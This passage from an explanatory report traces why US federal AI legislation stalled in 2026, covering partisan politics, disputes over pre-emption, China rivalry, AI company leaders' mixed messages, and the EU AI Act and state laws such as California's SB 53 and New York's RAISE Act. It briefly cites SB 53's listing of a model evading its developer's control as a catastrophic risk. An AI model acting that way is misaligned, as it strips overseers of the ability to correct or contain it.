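Sponsors had published or announced four of these proposals before Coxon resigned. The fifth came a day later, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack. The September warnings therefore drew attention to existing proposals, and the attack seems to have done more than any letter to produce new ones.

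Politics stopped them from going further that autumn. The House had one week left before it broke for the elections, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Voters then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders wanted a bill. But Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump can veto it. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the veto as a check on stricter bills.

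The people who want a law also disagree about its contents. The June draft would have overridden some state laws, so consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected, while software industry associations supported it. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". When Amodei published his November principles, Casar answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," and called for his ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Legislators who want audits can't easily vote for the same bill as those who want to outlaw the product, even though both take the danger seriously.

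A compromise in Congress might leave out the makers' concern about loss of control. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. That framework covers children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not loss of control.

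Rivalry with China gives opponents their strongest argument. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the June draft, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" with fifty separate state laws, as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The companies have also made this argument. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He also thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect that lead. Officials who oppose precautions can cite his reason for rejecting a pause and omit the rest. Coxon, however, thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about China and used that fear to justify moving faster.

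The companies also contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. By 2025 Altman had stopped asking for licences, and Brockman was helping to pay for a campaign against the author of New York's frontier AI law. Huang, whose company sells most of the chips, has opposed strict rules. Even Amodei's message is hard to summarise accurately. He said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly", and in November 2026 that the right choices could make the risks "very small". These statements are compatible, since he thinks the outcome depends on what people do, but a legislator could cite whichever one suited their position.

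Repetition may also have weakened the warnings. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the appeals of 30 November should sound familiar, because eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". It is rational for listeners to learn little from a second warning, because someone who warned in September will very probably warn again in November whatever has happened in between.

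The public had not tired of the subject, though. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Coxon's posts drew a very large audience after three years of similar statements by more famous people. People seem to tire only of speakers who keep repeating their warnings while continuing to build AI, and a new witness or incident can still renew attention. The lack of a federal law has more to do with the Republicans, who controlled the White House and both chambers in 2025 and 2026 and mostly favoured innovation over safeguards.

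### The laws that did pass

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, including its requirement that companies report safety tests of their most powerful models. In June 2026 he issued an order that asked companies for early access to new models but did not require them to provide it.

The European Union has the strongest law, the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024 and makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and make them restrict or withdraw a model. The makers' warnings contributed only a little to it, because the Commission had already proposed the Act in 2021 and OpenAI lobbied to narrow it.

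California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address risks closer to those the makers had warned about. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the causes it lists include a model that evades its developer's control. Few legislators would have written that into law in 2022. New York's Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Hendrix also mentions a frontier law from Illinois. These laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report problems. They do not let officials block a dangerous model in advance, a power Amodei now proposes.

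The company heads had mixed effects on the state laws. Much of the push for those laws came from outside advocates, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, but it failed after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Warnings by scientists and staff thus helped make catastrophe a respectable subject for a state law, but most of the companies helped keep the law weak.

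SB 53 also met part of the request that 13 employees made in June 2024. It requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify.
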